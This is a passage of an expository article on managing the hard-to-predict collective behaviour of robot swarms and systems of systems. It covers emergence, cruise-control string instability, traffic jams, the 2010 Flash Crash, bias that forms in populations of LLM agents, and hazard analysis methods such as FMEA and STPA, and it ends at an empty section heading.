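# Managing swarms and systems of systems whose collective behaviour is hard to predict

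## What swarms and systems of systems are

A swarm is a group of many robots, drones, vehicles or software agents, usually alike, that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours and surroundings, without a central controller. A system of systems combines systems that are each useful alone and remain independently managed. Swarm robotics took inspiration from animals such as flocking birds. Systems-of-systems engineering developed mainly in defence and has since spread to transport, energy and health care. In both fields, the group's behaviour depends on how its members interact, so even a careful check of every member does not establish whether the group is safe.

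In both swarms and systems of systems, a unit is one autonomous robot, vehicle, drone or software agent. The group is all the interacting units as a whole, and an operator is an organisation that runs some of the units and is accountable for them.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a swarm of cloakroom robots that collect, store and return jackets at public events with 50 to 10,000 attendees. Each robot has cameras and laser distance sensors. It learns about other robots only over short-range Bluetooth, which gives it the rough position or current state of those nearby, and no robot has a picture of the whole room. The user chooses how many robots to deploy and how fast they may go. The rest of the swarm's behaviour results from the robots' encounters with one another, the boxes and the public. A single owner could load the same program into every robot and replace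 that program overnight.

A quarry can be a small system of systems. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, by Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, applies two hazard analysis methods to a quarry where an excavator feeds a crusher and driverless haulers carry the broken rock to a second crusher. A wheel loader can call a hauler over, and the hauler reports back when it arrives. Nobody designed these machines to work together, and each could work in another quarry. Problems with the messages between them can be enough to create a hazard. If the loader's position reaches a hauler late, the hauler may fail to keep a safe distance, even though both machines' brakes and steering work perfectly.

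### Who controls the parts

SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, lists five characteristics and credits them to Mark Maier, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation:

- Operational independence: take the group apart, and each part can still do useful work.
- Managerial independence: the owners acquire the parts separately and run them, at least partly, for their own purposes, even while the parts belong to the group.
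- Evolutionary development: the group has no finished state, because parts arrive, leave and change versions.
- Emergent behaviour: the group does things that no part does alone.
- Geographic distribution: the parts are far enough apart that they mostly exchange information and not, say, power or materials.

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) argues that only the operational and managerial independence of the parts decides whether something is a system of systems. Its example is air defence, where radars, missile batteries and command posts form one network, which can sit on a single warship or stretch over hundreds of square miles. If one authority buys and commands the whole network, distance changes little besides the communication links. But when separate services buy the parts and each part can fight by itself, the designer of the whole can design only the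 interfaces between them, which Maier goes as far as calling the architecture.

By this test, the cloakroom swarm is not a system of systems. One robot could carry a jacket on its own, but nobody runs it for a separate purpose. The quarry is a less clear case than its usual label suggests, because a site management system sends the haulers on their missions and keeps them apart.

How much authority the centre has varies a good deal. Maier distinguished three types; ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Taxonomy of systems of systems* (2019), a joint international standard, has four. The addition is the "acknowledged" type, and SEBoK cites a 2008 paper by Judith Dahmann and K. Baldwin beside Maier's for the set. Imagine the quarry under four different arrangements, from the strongest centre to none:

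- In a directed system of systems, a central manager runs the whole for specific purposes and the parts normally take second place. The quarry company owns every machine and can order a hauler to wait.
- An acknowledged one has recognised objectives, a designated manager and a budget, but the parts keep their own owners, goals and funding. Contractors own the haulers. The site's coordinator can ask for a software change, and the contractors agree to it or they don't.
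- In a collaborative one, the parts cooperate more or less voluntarily towards agreed purposes. The contractors settle on a message format among themselves, and the crusher's owner turns away haulers that do not use it. Maier's example is the Internet, whose standards body writes protocols that it cannot enforce, while the large service providers can refuse to carry traffic that breaks them.
- A virtual one has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. Trucks from several quarries meet on a public road, each firm runs its own dispatch software, and nobody has planned the traffic that results. Maier's examples are the World Wide Web and national economies.

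SEBoK notes that most real cases combine several types and shift over time, as the Internet did after starting as a directed project of a US defence research agency. The standard may also change, since ISO/IEC/IEEE marked it for revision in December 2024.

The type matters because a designer can use it to judge which rules will hold. Maier pointed out that the designer of a directed system can, to an extent, require a part to act against its own advantage, but that this is unlikely to work in a collaborative system. For example, a company can easily impose a rule on its own fleet that the emptier hauler always gives way, but rival contractors will follow that rule only for about as long as each finds it worthwhile. Maier thought that many projects ran into trouble because their builders overestimated how much control they had. One of his examples was the International Space Station, whose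 modules depended on one another as tightly as the parts of a single machine. Separate national agencies built them, and the integrating organisation had limited influence over the delivery of a Russian component that all the others needed in order to fly.

Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues proposed renaming the virtual type, at the weak end of the scale, a "coalition of systems" in *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011). They disliked "virtual" because computing already uses the word for other things, and they thought "system" implied that somebody had built the whole on purpose. Members of a coalition work together, sometimes reluctantly, because it suits them. They may be competitors or openly hostile, and they may join, leave or change without telling anyone.

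Sommerville and colleagues give the example of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official inquiry named a single hurried sale of $4.1 billion in futures as the trigger. Trading programs belonging to many firms reacted to the sale and to one another. The researchers attribute the failure to this interaction, which produced conditions that no owner or developer had foreseen, and stress that software bugs did not cause it.

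A coalition is a system of systems whose members have different owners and no common manager. This definition also includes some collaborative groups, in which a shared body writes the rules but does not manage the members. No one has the authority to design safety into the whole coalition, but the owners can negotiate the protocols their systems use to communicate, and each can make its own system robust against what the others might do.

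### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interaction between units and that no unit shows alone. A traffic jam is emergent, since one car cannot form one. Emergent behaviour can also be desirable. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, a chapter on air traffic, count safety as emergent because it results from how pilots, aircraft and control centres work together and does not belong to any one of them.

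Writers disagree about whether emergence has to be surprising. The philosopher David Chalmers included unexpectedness in his account. Mark Bedau, also a philosopher, deliberately left it out because what surprises one person may not surprise another. Blom and colleagues report that Bedau instead classifies emergence by how the group's behaviour can be derived from its parts. Emergence is "resultant" if the behaviour can be derived without a simulation, "weak" if it can be derived only by simulating the interactions, and "strong" if even a simulation would not yield it. Bedau gave consciousness as an example of strong emergence, and he considered the scientific standing of this category poor. Engineers of swarms mostly have to deal with weak emergence.

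An emergent property can be predictable. Collision risk on ocean air routes is emergent because it is a property of the traffic rather than of any one aircraft. On some of these routes, analysts can calculate it with a formula, without any simulation, from the layout of parallel tracks, the traffic flows and statistics on how often aircraft stray far off course. The method dates from 1966.

The other case concerns a runway that taxiing aircraft often cross while others take off. The plan included an alarm to warn the air traffic controller of a conflict. Early assessments using fault trees and event trees, diagrams of how failures combine, estimated that the alarm would greatly reduce risk. Researchers then modelled the pilots, controllers and equipment acting over time and ran the model repeatedly with random variation (Monte Carlo simulation). In these simulations, the alarm reduced risk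 only slightly. In most runs where the alarm enabled the controller to warn a pilot, a pilot had already seen the conflict and begun to resolve it. When the pilots had missed a time-critical conflict, the alarm often did not help because the alert, the radio message or the response came too late.

The result surprised people who had relied on the diagrams, but anyone with the model could have derived it before the system went into service. Bedau had deterministic simulations in mind, which excludes Monte Carlo methods, so Blom and colleagues are using his category slightly more broadly than he intended. The distinction matters to engineers because a behaviour can be emergent and still predictable, so it is useful to find out what the prediction requires. Sometimes a formula is enough, but often it takes a simulation with realistic timing. In a coalition, the simulation may be possible in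 principle while nobody has the models to run it, because the members guard their information and change their systems without notice.

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, put the observer back in. They argue that whether a group of robots shows emergence, and whether it is a swarm at all, depends on how finely an observer looks, how much of the scene the observer takes in, and what the observer knows about the inner workings. Their example is six dots, evenly spaced, moving round a circle at constant speed. Several mechanisms could produce exactly this motion:

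- The dots are parts of one rigid object, like horses on a merry-go-round. There is a single thing turning, so nothing has emerged.
- The dots are separate but never react to one another; some outside force carries each of them round. Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence.
- Each dot is a robot with a one-bit sensor. If it detects another robot in a cone ahead, it turns one way at full rate, and otherwise it turns the other way. The circle forms out of these reactions, which makes it weak emergence.
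- Each robot runs a controller that somebody wrote specifically to form a circle around a target and keep the spacing even. This is weak emergence too, but on their checklist the group is not a swarm.

The checklist requires several similar units, a recognisable group behaviour, units that sense and act for themselves, local interaction, and no leader or external control. A flock of starlings meets these criteria, but a drone light show does not. Requiring similar units is stricter than common usage, and Vega and Nowzari would describe a mixed group as several swarms.

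Only part of this depends on the observer. The number of units does, since a closer look can turn six things into one. But whether a robot's motion depends on its neighbours is a fact about its controller, which an observer can check by reading the code. So the example seems to show that observers can be ignorant of which kind of emergence they are looking at. This is a weaker claim than that the kind is subjective, but it still matters for safety, because recordings of where the units went can't be used to predict what will happen when something breaks. If one of the six stops suddenly, the one behind will drive into it if the units follow fixed paths, whereas units that react to one another will change course, perhaps into something worse.

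### Hazard, requirement, assurance and safety case

Safety engineers have their own vocabulary for dealing with such possibilities, and the cloakroom supplies an example of each term.

A hazard is a state of the group that can lead to harm. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of robots blocking critical paths in the cloakroom. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), a later study of the same case, lists the harms to prevent as injuries from collisions and fire risks from obstructions. A row of robots in front of an exit hurts nobody by itself, but it can be deadly if people need to get out.

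A group-level requirement is a measurable limit on what the whole group may do. One of the cloakroom's requirements is that, at any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be outside the delivery site and not have moved for more than ten seconds. With fifty robots, for example, the limit is four. A robot that receives information only from its neighbours cannot determine whether the group is meeting this requirement.

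Assurance is the planned work that justifies confidence that a system meets its requirements. For the cloakroom, this work includes expert review and simulation. AERoS, a process for assuring emergent behaviour, divides the work into stages.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim might be that these robots are safe enough to run this cloakroom on a dry, smooth floor. Claims about each hazard support the top claim, and evidence from tests and analysis supports those. Because the top claim covers only the stated environment, evidence from a dry floor does not support a claim about a wet one.

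Under existing standards, a safety case for a swarm cannot rest on certificates for its robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues looked at the ISO standards for service robots (such as ISO 13482) and industrial robots (such as ISO 10218) and concluded that they cover individual robots but not the safety of the swarm as a whole. That was the position in early 2023, and later editions of the standards may differ.

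An inspector can measure one robot's weight, its speed and the force of its bumps, but these measurements don't show how many robots will end up in a doorway. Behaviour that is good in one robot can even create a hazard in a group. Stopping when a person comes close is cautious, but if thirty robots do it at once while a crowd is heading for the exit, they block its way, even though each is behaving exactly as its certificate requires. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a policy paper from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that nobody can claim confidence in a complex system's safety without understanding its emergent properties.

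Another obstacle is that existing standards for autonomous systems largely assume that engineers write requirements, design a product to meet them, build it and then test it before release. Abeywickrama and colleagues think this sequence is unlikely to suit a swarm, whose designers write rules for each robot and then find out how the group behaves.

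## Why a group behaves differently from its members

Unexpected group behaviour has a few recurring causes, and researchers have quantified four of them. A disturbance can grow as it passes from unit to unit. Crowding can turn smooth movement into a jam. Units can influence one another through a shared signal, such as a price. Units that start without a preference can settle on a shared habit that favours one option. In each case, every unit may be working as designed, unlike in problems such as a partly broken unit misleading its neighbours, identical units all reacting at the same instant, or remote staff receiving more alarms than they can answer.

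### Disturbances that grow along a chain

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it when the gap to the vehicle ahead gets too small. Suppose the leader of a line of such cars briefly slows by 6 mph. The second car's sensors detect the change late, after the gap has shrunk. To restore the gap, the second car must travel more slowly than the leader for a while, so it slows by more than 6 mph, and the third car must respond to a larger drop in speed. Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass back along the line, and string unstable if they can grow.

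Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from two manufacturers, all of model year 2018 and on general sale in the United States. They first drove each car behind a lead car that changed speed in set patterns, and recorded both cars by satellite positioning. They could not read the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a simple model to its behaviour:

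acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

T is the car's target time gap, and k₁ and k₂ are how strongly it reacts to an error in the gap and to a speed difference. The model also includes a delay in sensing the gap and the car ahead. With the fitted values, the model was string unstable for all seven cars, at both their closest and most distant following settings.

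Without the delay, this model is string stable only if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. The full-size sedan in the test, at its closest setting, had k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and T = 0.82 seconds, which gives 0.59. None of the fourteen combinations of car and setting reaches 1. This calculation is only an illustration; the researchers kept the delay in and solved the equations numerically. The delay makes string stability harder to achieve. If it is longer than T, no values of k₁ and k₂ make the model string stable, and the sedan's fitted delay was 0.95 seconds.

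They then checked the prediction on the road. Seven identical sedans, with cruise control set to the closest following distance, followed a computer-controlled lead car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one before it, until the seventh fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph. The model fitted to the two-car tests had correctly predicted that the dip would grow, but only to 21 mph.

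Growth from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars averages about 23% per car. This growth compounds, so even at 10% per car a disturbance is 2.6 times as large after ten cars. At 23% it would be nearly eight times as large, enough for a 6 mph dip to bring a line travelling at 50 mph almost to a halt. These figures assume that every car multiplies the dip by the same factor, which is only roughly true of real cars.

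A passenger in any one of these cars would have noticed little wrong. The fault is a ratio slightly above one, which becomes dangerous only in a line of cars, and the length of that line depends on the car model. In simulations using the fitted values, one mid-size SUV at its closest setting had problems in lines of more than four vehicles, while the limit for a hybrid hatchback was fifteen. Some simulated lines ended with a gap of zero, though the simulation left out the emergency braking that real cars have.

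A string-unstable system can still damp some disturbances. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found this for lines of moderate size in an earlier test of a 2015 electric car. Human drivers amplify disturbances too, and the tests of the 2018 cars did not include them for comparison, so commercial cruise control might still be an improvement. The results for 2018 models do not carry over to cars built since, but they show that a manufacturer can sell a system that works well behind one car and badly in a line of cars using the same system. Better designs were already known at the time. A system that keeps a constant time gap can be string stable if its designer tunes it for that, and cars that exchange data by radio can follow one another closely without amplifying disturbances.

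### Crowding and the sudden jam

How strongly a driver reacts to the car ahead depends on the distance between them. On a nearly empty road, the difference between 150 and 200 metres hardly matters, but in heavy traffic a difference of a few metres changes how fast drivers dare to go. The same drivers can therefore damp disturbances at low density and amplify them at high density, with a threshold somewhere in between. Blom and colleagues compare crossing this threshold to the melting of ice, because a relatively small rise in the number of cars can abruptly cut speed and, with it, the total flow. They note that air traffic largely avoids this kind of collapse because controllers cap the flow.

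In the best-known demonstration, *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2008), 22 people were asked to drive round a 230-metre circular track at about 30 km/h. Each car had about 10.5 metres of track, including its own length, and there were no junctions, hills or obstacles. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small differences in speed grew until several cars at a time were standing still. The jam then moved backwards round the circle at roughly 20 km/h, as drivers left it at the front and others joined it at the back.

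On a straight road, a growing disturbance eventually passes the last car, but on a circular road it comes back to the driver who started it. This makes the circle a severe test. It is also a convenient one, because the jam can't have come from outside.

Testing a single density does not establish a threshold. The same group of researchers later varied the number of cars on a larger circuit inside a stadium. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) reported free flow at low densities, jams at high ones, and signs that either state could persist at an intermediate density. That last result complicates swarm testing, because a group near the threshold may run smoothly through a whole trial and then jam in operation after a disturbance no larger than those it had absorbed before.

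A single unit can also clear the jam. Stern and colleagues showed in 2018 that one autonomous car on a ring track could eliminate the stop-and-go waves of the human drivers around it, as Gunter and colleagues report in their study of the seven 2018 cars. The car travels close to the average speed and lets the gap ahead of it grow and shrink, which absorbs the wave. A single-lane ring favours this method because nobody can overtake and one car sets the pace for everyone. On a motorway, other drivers could move into the gap.

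The number of units in a swarm is therefore itself a safety setting. A rule that works for twenty cloakroom robots may fail for forty with the same software.

### Feedback through something everyone reads

Cars in a queue respond to a neighbour. Units can also affect one another without being neighbours or exchanging a message, by changing something that all of them monitor. In a financial market, that something is the record of prices and trades. The Flash Crash is the best-documented case, thanks to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The regulators describe a loop:

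1. A mutual fund company made the big futures sale through a program that had 75,000 share-index contracts to sell. The program set its pace at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, and took no account of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to one another. In one span of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, and ended up holding only some 200 more than before.
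3. This passing back and forth raised the trading volume, so the selling program sped up, although hardly anyone was buying to keep.
4. As prices fell, other firms paused their own systems or withdrew, which left still fewer buyers, and the fall spread from futures to individual shares.

A short calculation shows why step 3 matters. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands another h times within the minute. Each sale then adds 0.09 × (1 + h) contracts to the program's next target. Once h exceeds about ten, each sale adds more than one contract, so the selling keeps growing, much as the dip grew along the line of sedans. The model is far too simple for a real market, but it shows that selling a modest fixed share of the volume, which sounds cautious, is so only if the volume doesn't depend on the program's own sales.

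At 2:45:28 in the afternoon, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, futures prices steadied and soon began to rise. The pause did not immediately settle the coupled markets for individual shares. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000 before most prices returned to normal at around three o'clock.

People still disagree about the cause. CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on the big sale, which made up less than 9% of the trading volume while it lasted. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the exchange's records and found that the high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.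 He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but it is doubtful how much they affected the market that afternoon. Sommerville and colleagues attribute the crash mainly to the interaction itself.

These accounts disagree mostly about the initial trigger. They agree much more about what followed, when automated systems reacted to conditions that other automated systems had just created. If this feedback loop was the real weakness, banning one trigger would have left the loop in place for the next. The evidence that the pause helped is weaker than its fame suggests, because it happened only once and buyers might have returned anyway. But the timing is striking and consistent with how a pause works, by interrupting the loop and giving slower participants time to assess the situation.

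### Habits that no member started with

Some units learn from experience, which in a group consists largely of what the other units did. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), using agents built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In their naming game, software picks two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent receives a record of its last five encounters and no hint that a larger group exists.

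With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter after about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also settled on a single letter. The experiment rewarded agreement only between two players at a time, not across the group.

More surprisingly, some letters won far more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no preference. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and followed one model, Llama 3.1, step by step. Agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one encounter the figure was 48.7%, still neutral, and agents almost always repeated their letter if it had matched and switched if it had not. After two encounters, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

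The preference came from how the model handled mixed experience. An agent that plays M and meets Q, then plays Q and meets M, has failed twice. It then chooses M 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history should choose Q equally often, but it does so only 45% of the time. Testing fresh agents can't reveal this imbalance, because they have no history. In the group, the imbalance grows because each extra M makes other agents more likely to have successful encounters with M.

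So the bias came from how an individual agent responds to situations that only a group produces. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* to simulate groups of any size. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers recorded a model's choice probabilities in each state and ran the simulations from that table, without running the model again. The results agreed closely with direct runs. Because the group's bias can be derived by simulating its members' individual responses, it is a case of weak emergence.

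Researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of socially sensitive words. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes created a new one, and sometimes reversed it. Given "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more switched to "gay". As groups of GPT-4o agents grew, the share of runs that ended with the favoured word of one pair rose from 63% to 72%, then 98%, then 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A trial with twenty units may therefore show a mixture of outcomes that disappears in the full deployment.

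In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) proposes that agreement grows in a group because one agent's random choice becomes evidence for the next, and he also reports an independent experiment. In his model, each agent holds a probability for each of K words. A speaker sends one word drawn at random from its probabilities, and the listener shifts its own probabilities towards that word by a fraction α. Tanaka measures agreement by summing the squares of the group's average probabilities for each word, which gives 1/K for an even split and 1 for consensus. Starting from an even split among N agents, each exchange raises this measure on average by (α²/N²) × (1 − 1/K). If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, the rise would be zero and the group would stay undecided.

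The number of exchanges a group needs to reach agreement by chance alone grows with N², the square of the number of agents. A group a hundred times larger needs ten thousand times as many exchanges, or a hundred times as many per agent, and in that time even a weak preference can determine the outcome. Tanaka's runs with GPT-4o fit this pattern. When eight agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 agents it was consistently "Cat".

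Other work has loosened the assumption that identical agents meet at random:

- Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours and ran 432 games on eight networks. More centralised networks, with tight clusters and long paths between them, kept more rival conventions alive. A longer memory made them settle sooner, but into a split.
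- De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, varied the randomness of the models' output in groups of 150. They summarise that consensus always came, but their own results include an exception: with one model at the least random setting, about seven words were still in use late in the run, and the group had not agreed after 175,000 encounters.
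- In groups that mix models from seven families, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's convention takes over. It leaves open whether a test outside the group could identify that model in advance.

Established conventions can also be fragile. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival word and counted how many it took to convert everyone else. With one model, a single agent among 48 (2%) was enough, while another model required 67%. Conventions that the group's bias favoured were harder to dislodge.

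Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the rules of the original study's game make agreement almost automatic, and that the models may be repeating what they learned from published research on such games. They showed the instructions to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice is the best move, though fewer could predict where the group would end up. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked assumed a single partner, and that a large group would stay divided if each agent kept to its first successful choice. They add that recognising the game gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q, or to abandon a convention when a few agents persist with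 a different one.

The reply seems right about the bias, which is what matters for safety. The criticism is stronger against using such groups as stand-ins for human society. An engineer who has to predict what the agents will do can mostly ignore whether they do it spontaneously or from memory. A more practical worry is that the results may not apply to newer models or other tasks. Most of these experiments used models released between 2023 and early 2025, and choosing between two words is very different from dispatching vehicles. Nobody has yet shown a comparable bias causing an accident.

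### What to measure

Each mechanism points to a quantity that the test of a single unit, alone and freshly started, will miss.

- **Gain.** Vary the behaviour of one unit and record how much larger or smaller the next unit's response is, for quick changes and slow ones. The cruise control tests used dips of 6 to 20 mph as well as speeds held for half a minute. A ratio above one at any rhythm is a warning. Because the two-car model underestimated the real line, the designer also needs a trial with as many units as the longest chain expected in use.
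- **Density.** Add units to the same space step by step, recording total flow and the spread of speeds, and then take them away again. If the jam persists at a density that was fine on the way up, the cap belongs below the point where it finally clears.
- **Coupling.** List everything that one unit changes and another reads. Blom and colleagues borrow four headings for this: physical dependence, shared data, shared location (one storm can reroute distant aircraft) and logical links such as human decisions. For each item, measure how strongly a unit's action returns to it through the others, and how fast. If every hauler in a quarry heads for the crusher with the shortest reported queue, the queue report is such a loop.
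- **Shared information.** Test units with the histories they will acquire in the group, and at the size of the real deployment. Check too whether they hold the same picture of the situation. Blom and colleagues describe how differences that none of the participants can detect may turn correct procedures into harmful ones, and they count the runway collision at Linate in 2001 and the mid-air collision at Überlingen in 2002 among the fatal outcomes of this kind of emergent behaviour.

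Testing histories is the hardest of these to do thoroughly. With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent had 1,365 possible states, few enough to check one by one. With ten words and the same memory, it would have about ten billion, and an agent that keeps free-text notes has more than anyone could list, so the designer has to choose which histories to test.

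## Finding the group's hazards and setting its safety requirements

Before engineers can set limits for a group, they have to list the states in which it could hurt someone. No formula produces this list. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) describes the procedure as brainstorming every hazard that anyone can think of, however implausible. Analysts can start from a broken unit, from a command that one part gives another, or from simulated runs of the whole group, but each starting point leaves some hazards out. The cloakroom robots that all stop for a crowd, and so block its way to the exit, are a good test case because none of them is broken.

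### Starting from a broken unit

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a component can fail and work out what each failure does to the whole system. Winfield and Nembrini extended the method to a swarm by treating each robot as a component.

The robots have short-range radio and no information about position. Each one broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. A robot that loses contact with a neighbour counts how many of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. If the count is at or below a threshold, normally two or three, the robot turns round, which keeps the swarm together. Robots that can see a target beacon turn back after every lost contact. This difference in movement draws the whole swarm to the beacon, which it then surrounds. Marine robots might contain an oil spill this way.

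The researchers listed five group behaviours: staying together, maintaining a radio network, moving to the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon. They also listed six types of fault: in the motors, the radio, the collision-avoidance sensors, the beacon sensor, the control system, or all of these at once. For each of the 30 combinations, they judged what would happen if a few robots, under 5% of the swarm, had the fault. Fifteen combinations had no effect on the group, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious effect.

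All six serious cases involve a robot that cannot travel but stays in radio contact. The others still treat it as a member and keep close to it, so it anchors the swarm. Three of the cases result from motor failure and three from a control fault that leaves the robot standing or spinning. Total power loss is much less serious, because the robot drops out of the network and the others drive round it. An engineer who examined only one robot would probably have ranked total power loss as the worst of these faults.

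However, the ratings depend on the swarm's purpose. Winfield and Nembrini called a fault serious if it could stop the swarm from doing its job. They rated robots that lose their radio and wander off, and robots that bump into obstacles, as minor problems. In a cloakroom full of guests, these two faults might well be the most serious. Anyone who reuses such a table should therefore rate the effects again by the harm they could do to people in the new setting.

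The analysis covers only random faults inside the robots. Winfield and Nembrini left out external disturbances such as radio noise, which Nembrini had studied separately, and design errors, which they thought much harder to analyse for a whole swarm. They reasoned that a swarm has no shared components, so its only internal hazards are faults in individual robots. A table built on this reasoning can't include the blocked exit or the growing disturbance in the line of seven cruise-control cars. The assumption that few robots fail also excludes a software error that stops all of them at once.

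### Starting from a command

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. Analysts therefore examine the commands each controller sends to the rest of the system and when it sends them.

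Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, demonstrate the method on a quarry with driverless haulers. A fleet control system normally directs the haulers, but a person with a remote control can take over one of them, for instance to remove it for repair. The analysis has four steps:

1. The team names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are injury or death and damaged equipment. The hazards include a hauler that fails to keep a safe distance from people and one that enters a dangerous area.
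2. The team draws the control structure, which shows who can send which command to whom. The remote operator asks fleet control for a hauler, fleet control grants or rejects the request, and if it grants it, it tells the hauler to accept the remote control. Later, the operator can hand the hauler back.
3. For each command, the team considers four possibilities: that its absence causes a hazard, that its presence does, that it comes too early, too late or out of order, and that it stops too soon or lasts too long.
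4. For each command that turns out to be unsafe in one of these ways, the team works out how this could come about.

If the operator's request is lost, there is no direct danger, and if it arrives late, the operator is only annoyed. But an unintended request could detach a hauler from fleet control without the operator knowing, while people are standing near it. Because of a software fault or a transmission error, fleet control could also mistakenly tell a hauler to accept the remote control, and the hauler might then be moving with no controller connected to it. Baumgart and Punnekkat found 15 unsafe control actions in their first session, even though they had simplified the case.

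They still conclude that STPA is essentially suited to static, monolithic systems. Their main objection is that analysts consider one control action at a time, so they miss combinations of actions, cascades of failures and changes of state. Three problems in particular can escape them:

- Machines may disagree about the state of the system. Fleet control may have recorded that the operator handed a hauler back, while the hauler is still waiting for the remote control.
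- Two machines may each wait for a message from the other, although every message so far was correct.
- The design may include a safe state, such as "parked with brakes on", that the machine cannot reach from its current state.

To find such problems, Baumgart and Punnekkat add the machines' states to the analysis and use Petri nets, a mathematical notation for tracing which combinations of states several machines can reach together.

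Their verdict on STPA seems too sweeping, but the objection behind it is sound. Engineers already apply the method to groups. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) covers coordinating vehicles that may come from different companies. An analyst can draw a control structure with many controllers. The difficulty comes in the third step, where a cloakroom robot's command to stop near a person looks harmless unless the analyst considers thirty such commands together.

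Considering commands to different machines together is a lot of work. Suppose each of ten haulers can receive any of six commands. An analyst who considers each command to each hauler separately has 60 cases to check, but there are about 60 million ways to send one command to every hauler. If the haulers are interchangeable, only the number receiving each command matters, and the total falls to 3,003.

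Kopeikin's MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), also uses abstraction to keep the number of combinations manageable. His extension of STPA, called STPA-Teaming, searches systematically for unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers. It concentrates on how a team divides authority and looks for cases where nobody is responsible for something, two controllers both are, a handover goes wrong, or the controllers have different ideas of who is in charge. He applied it to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is better evidence than a demonstration on a system with no earlier analysis for comparison, but it is only one case, and the analyst also designed the method.

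In *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025), Pennington, Johnson and colleagues apply a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to people working with autonomous systems. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues used it in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (2026) to analyse a five-day Norwegian military course in which trainees flew up to three drones. The trainees took turns as mission operator, who assigns the tasks, and vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries. The analysts examined nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication and predictability. They found that trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, especially when the two were swapping roles. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link failed, but the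 operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue its task.

An FMEA of the drones would not have found a misunderstood order, because that is not a fault in any single drone. But the course had only three drones, and its difficulties were mostly between people and machines, so it provides little evidence about whether the method can find hazards that arise among hundreds of units.

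### Starting from simulated runs

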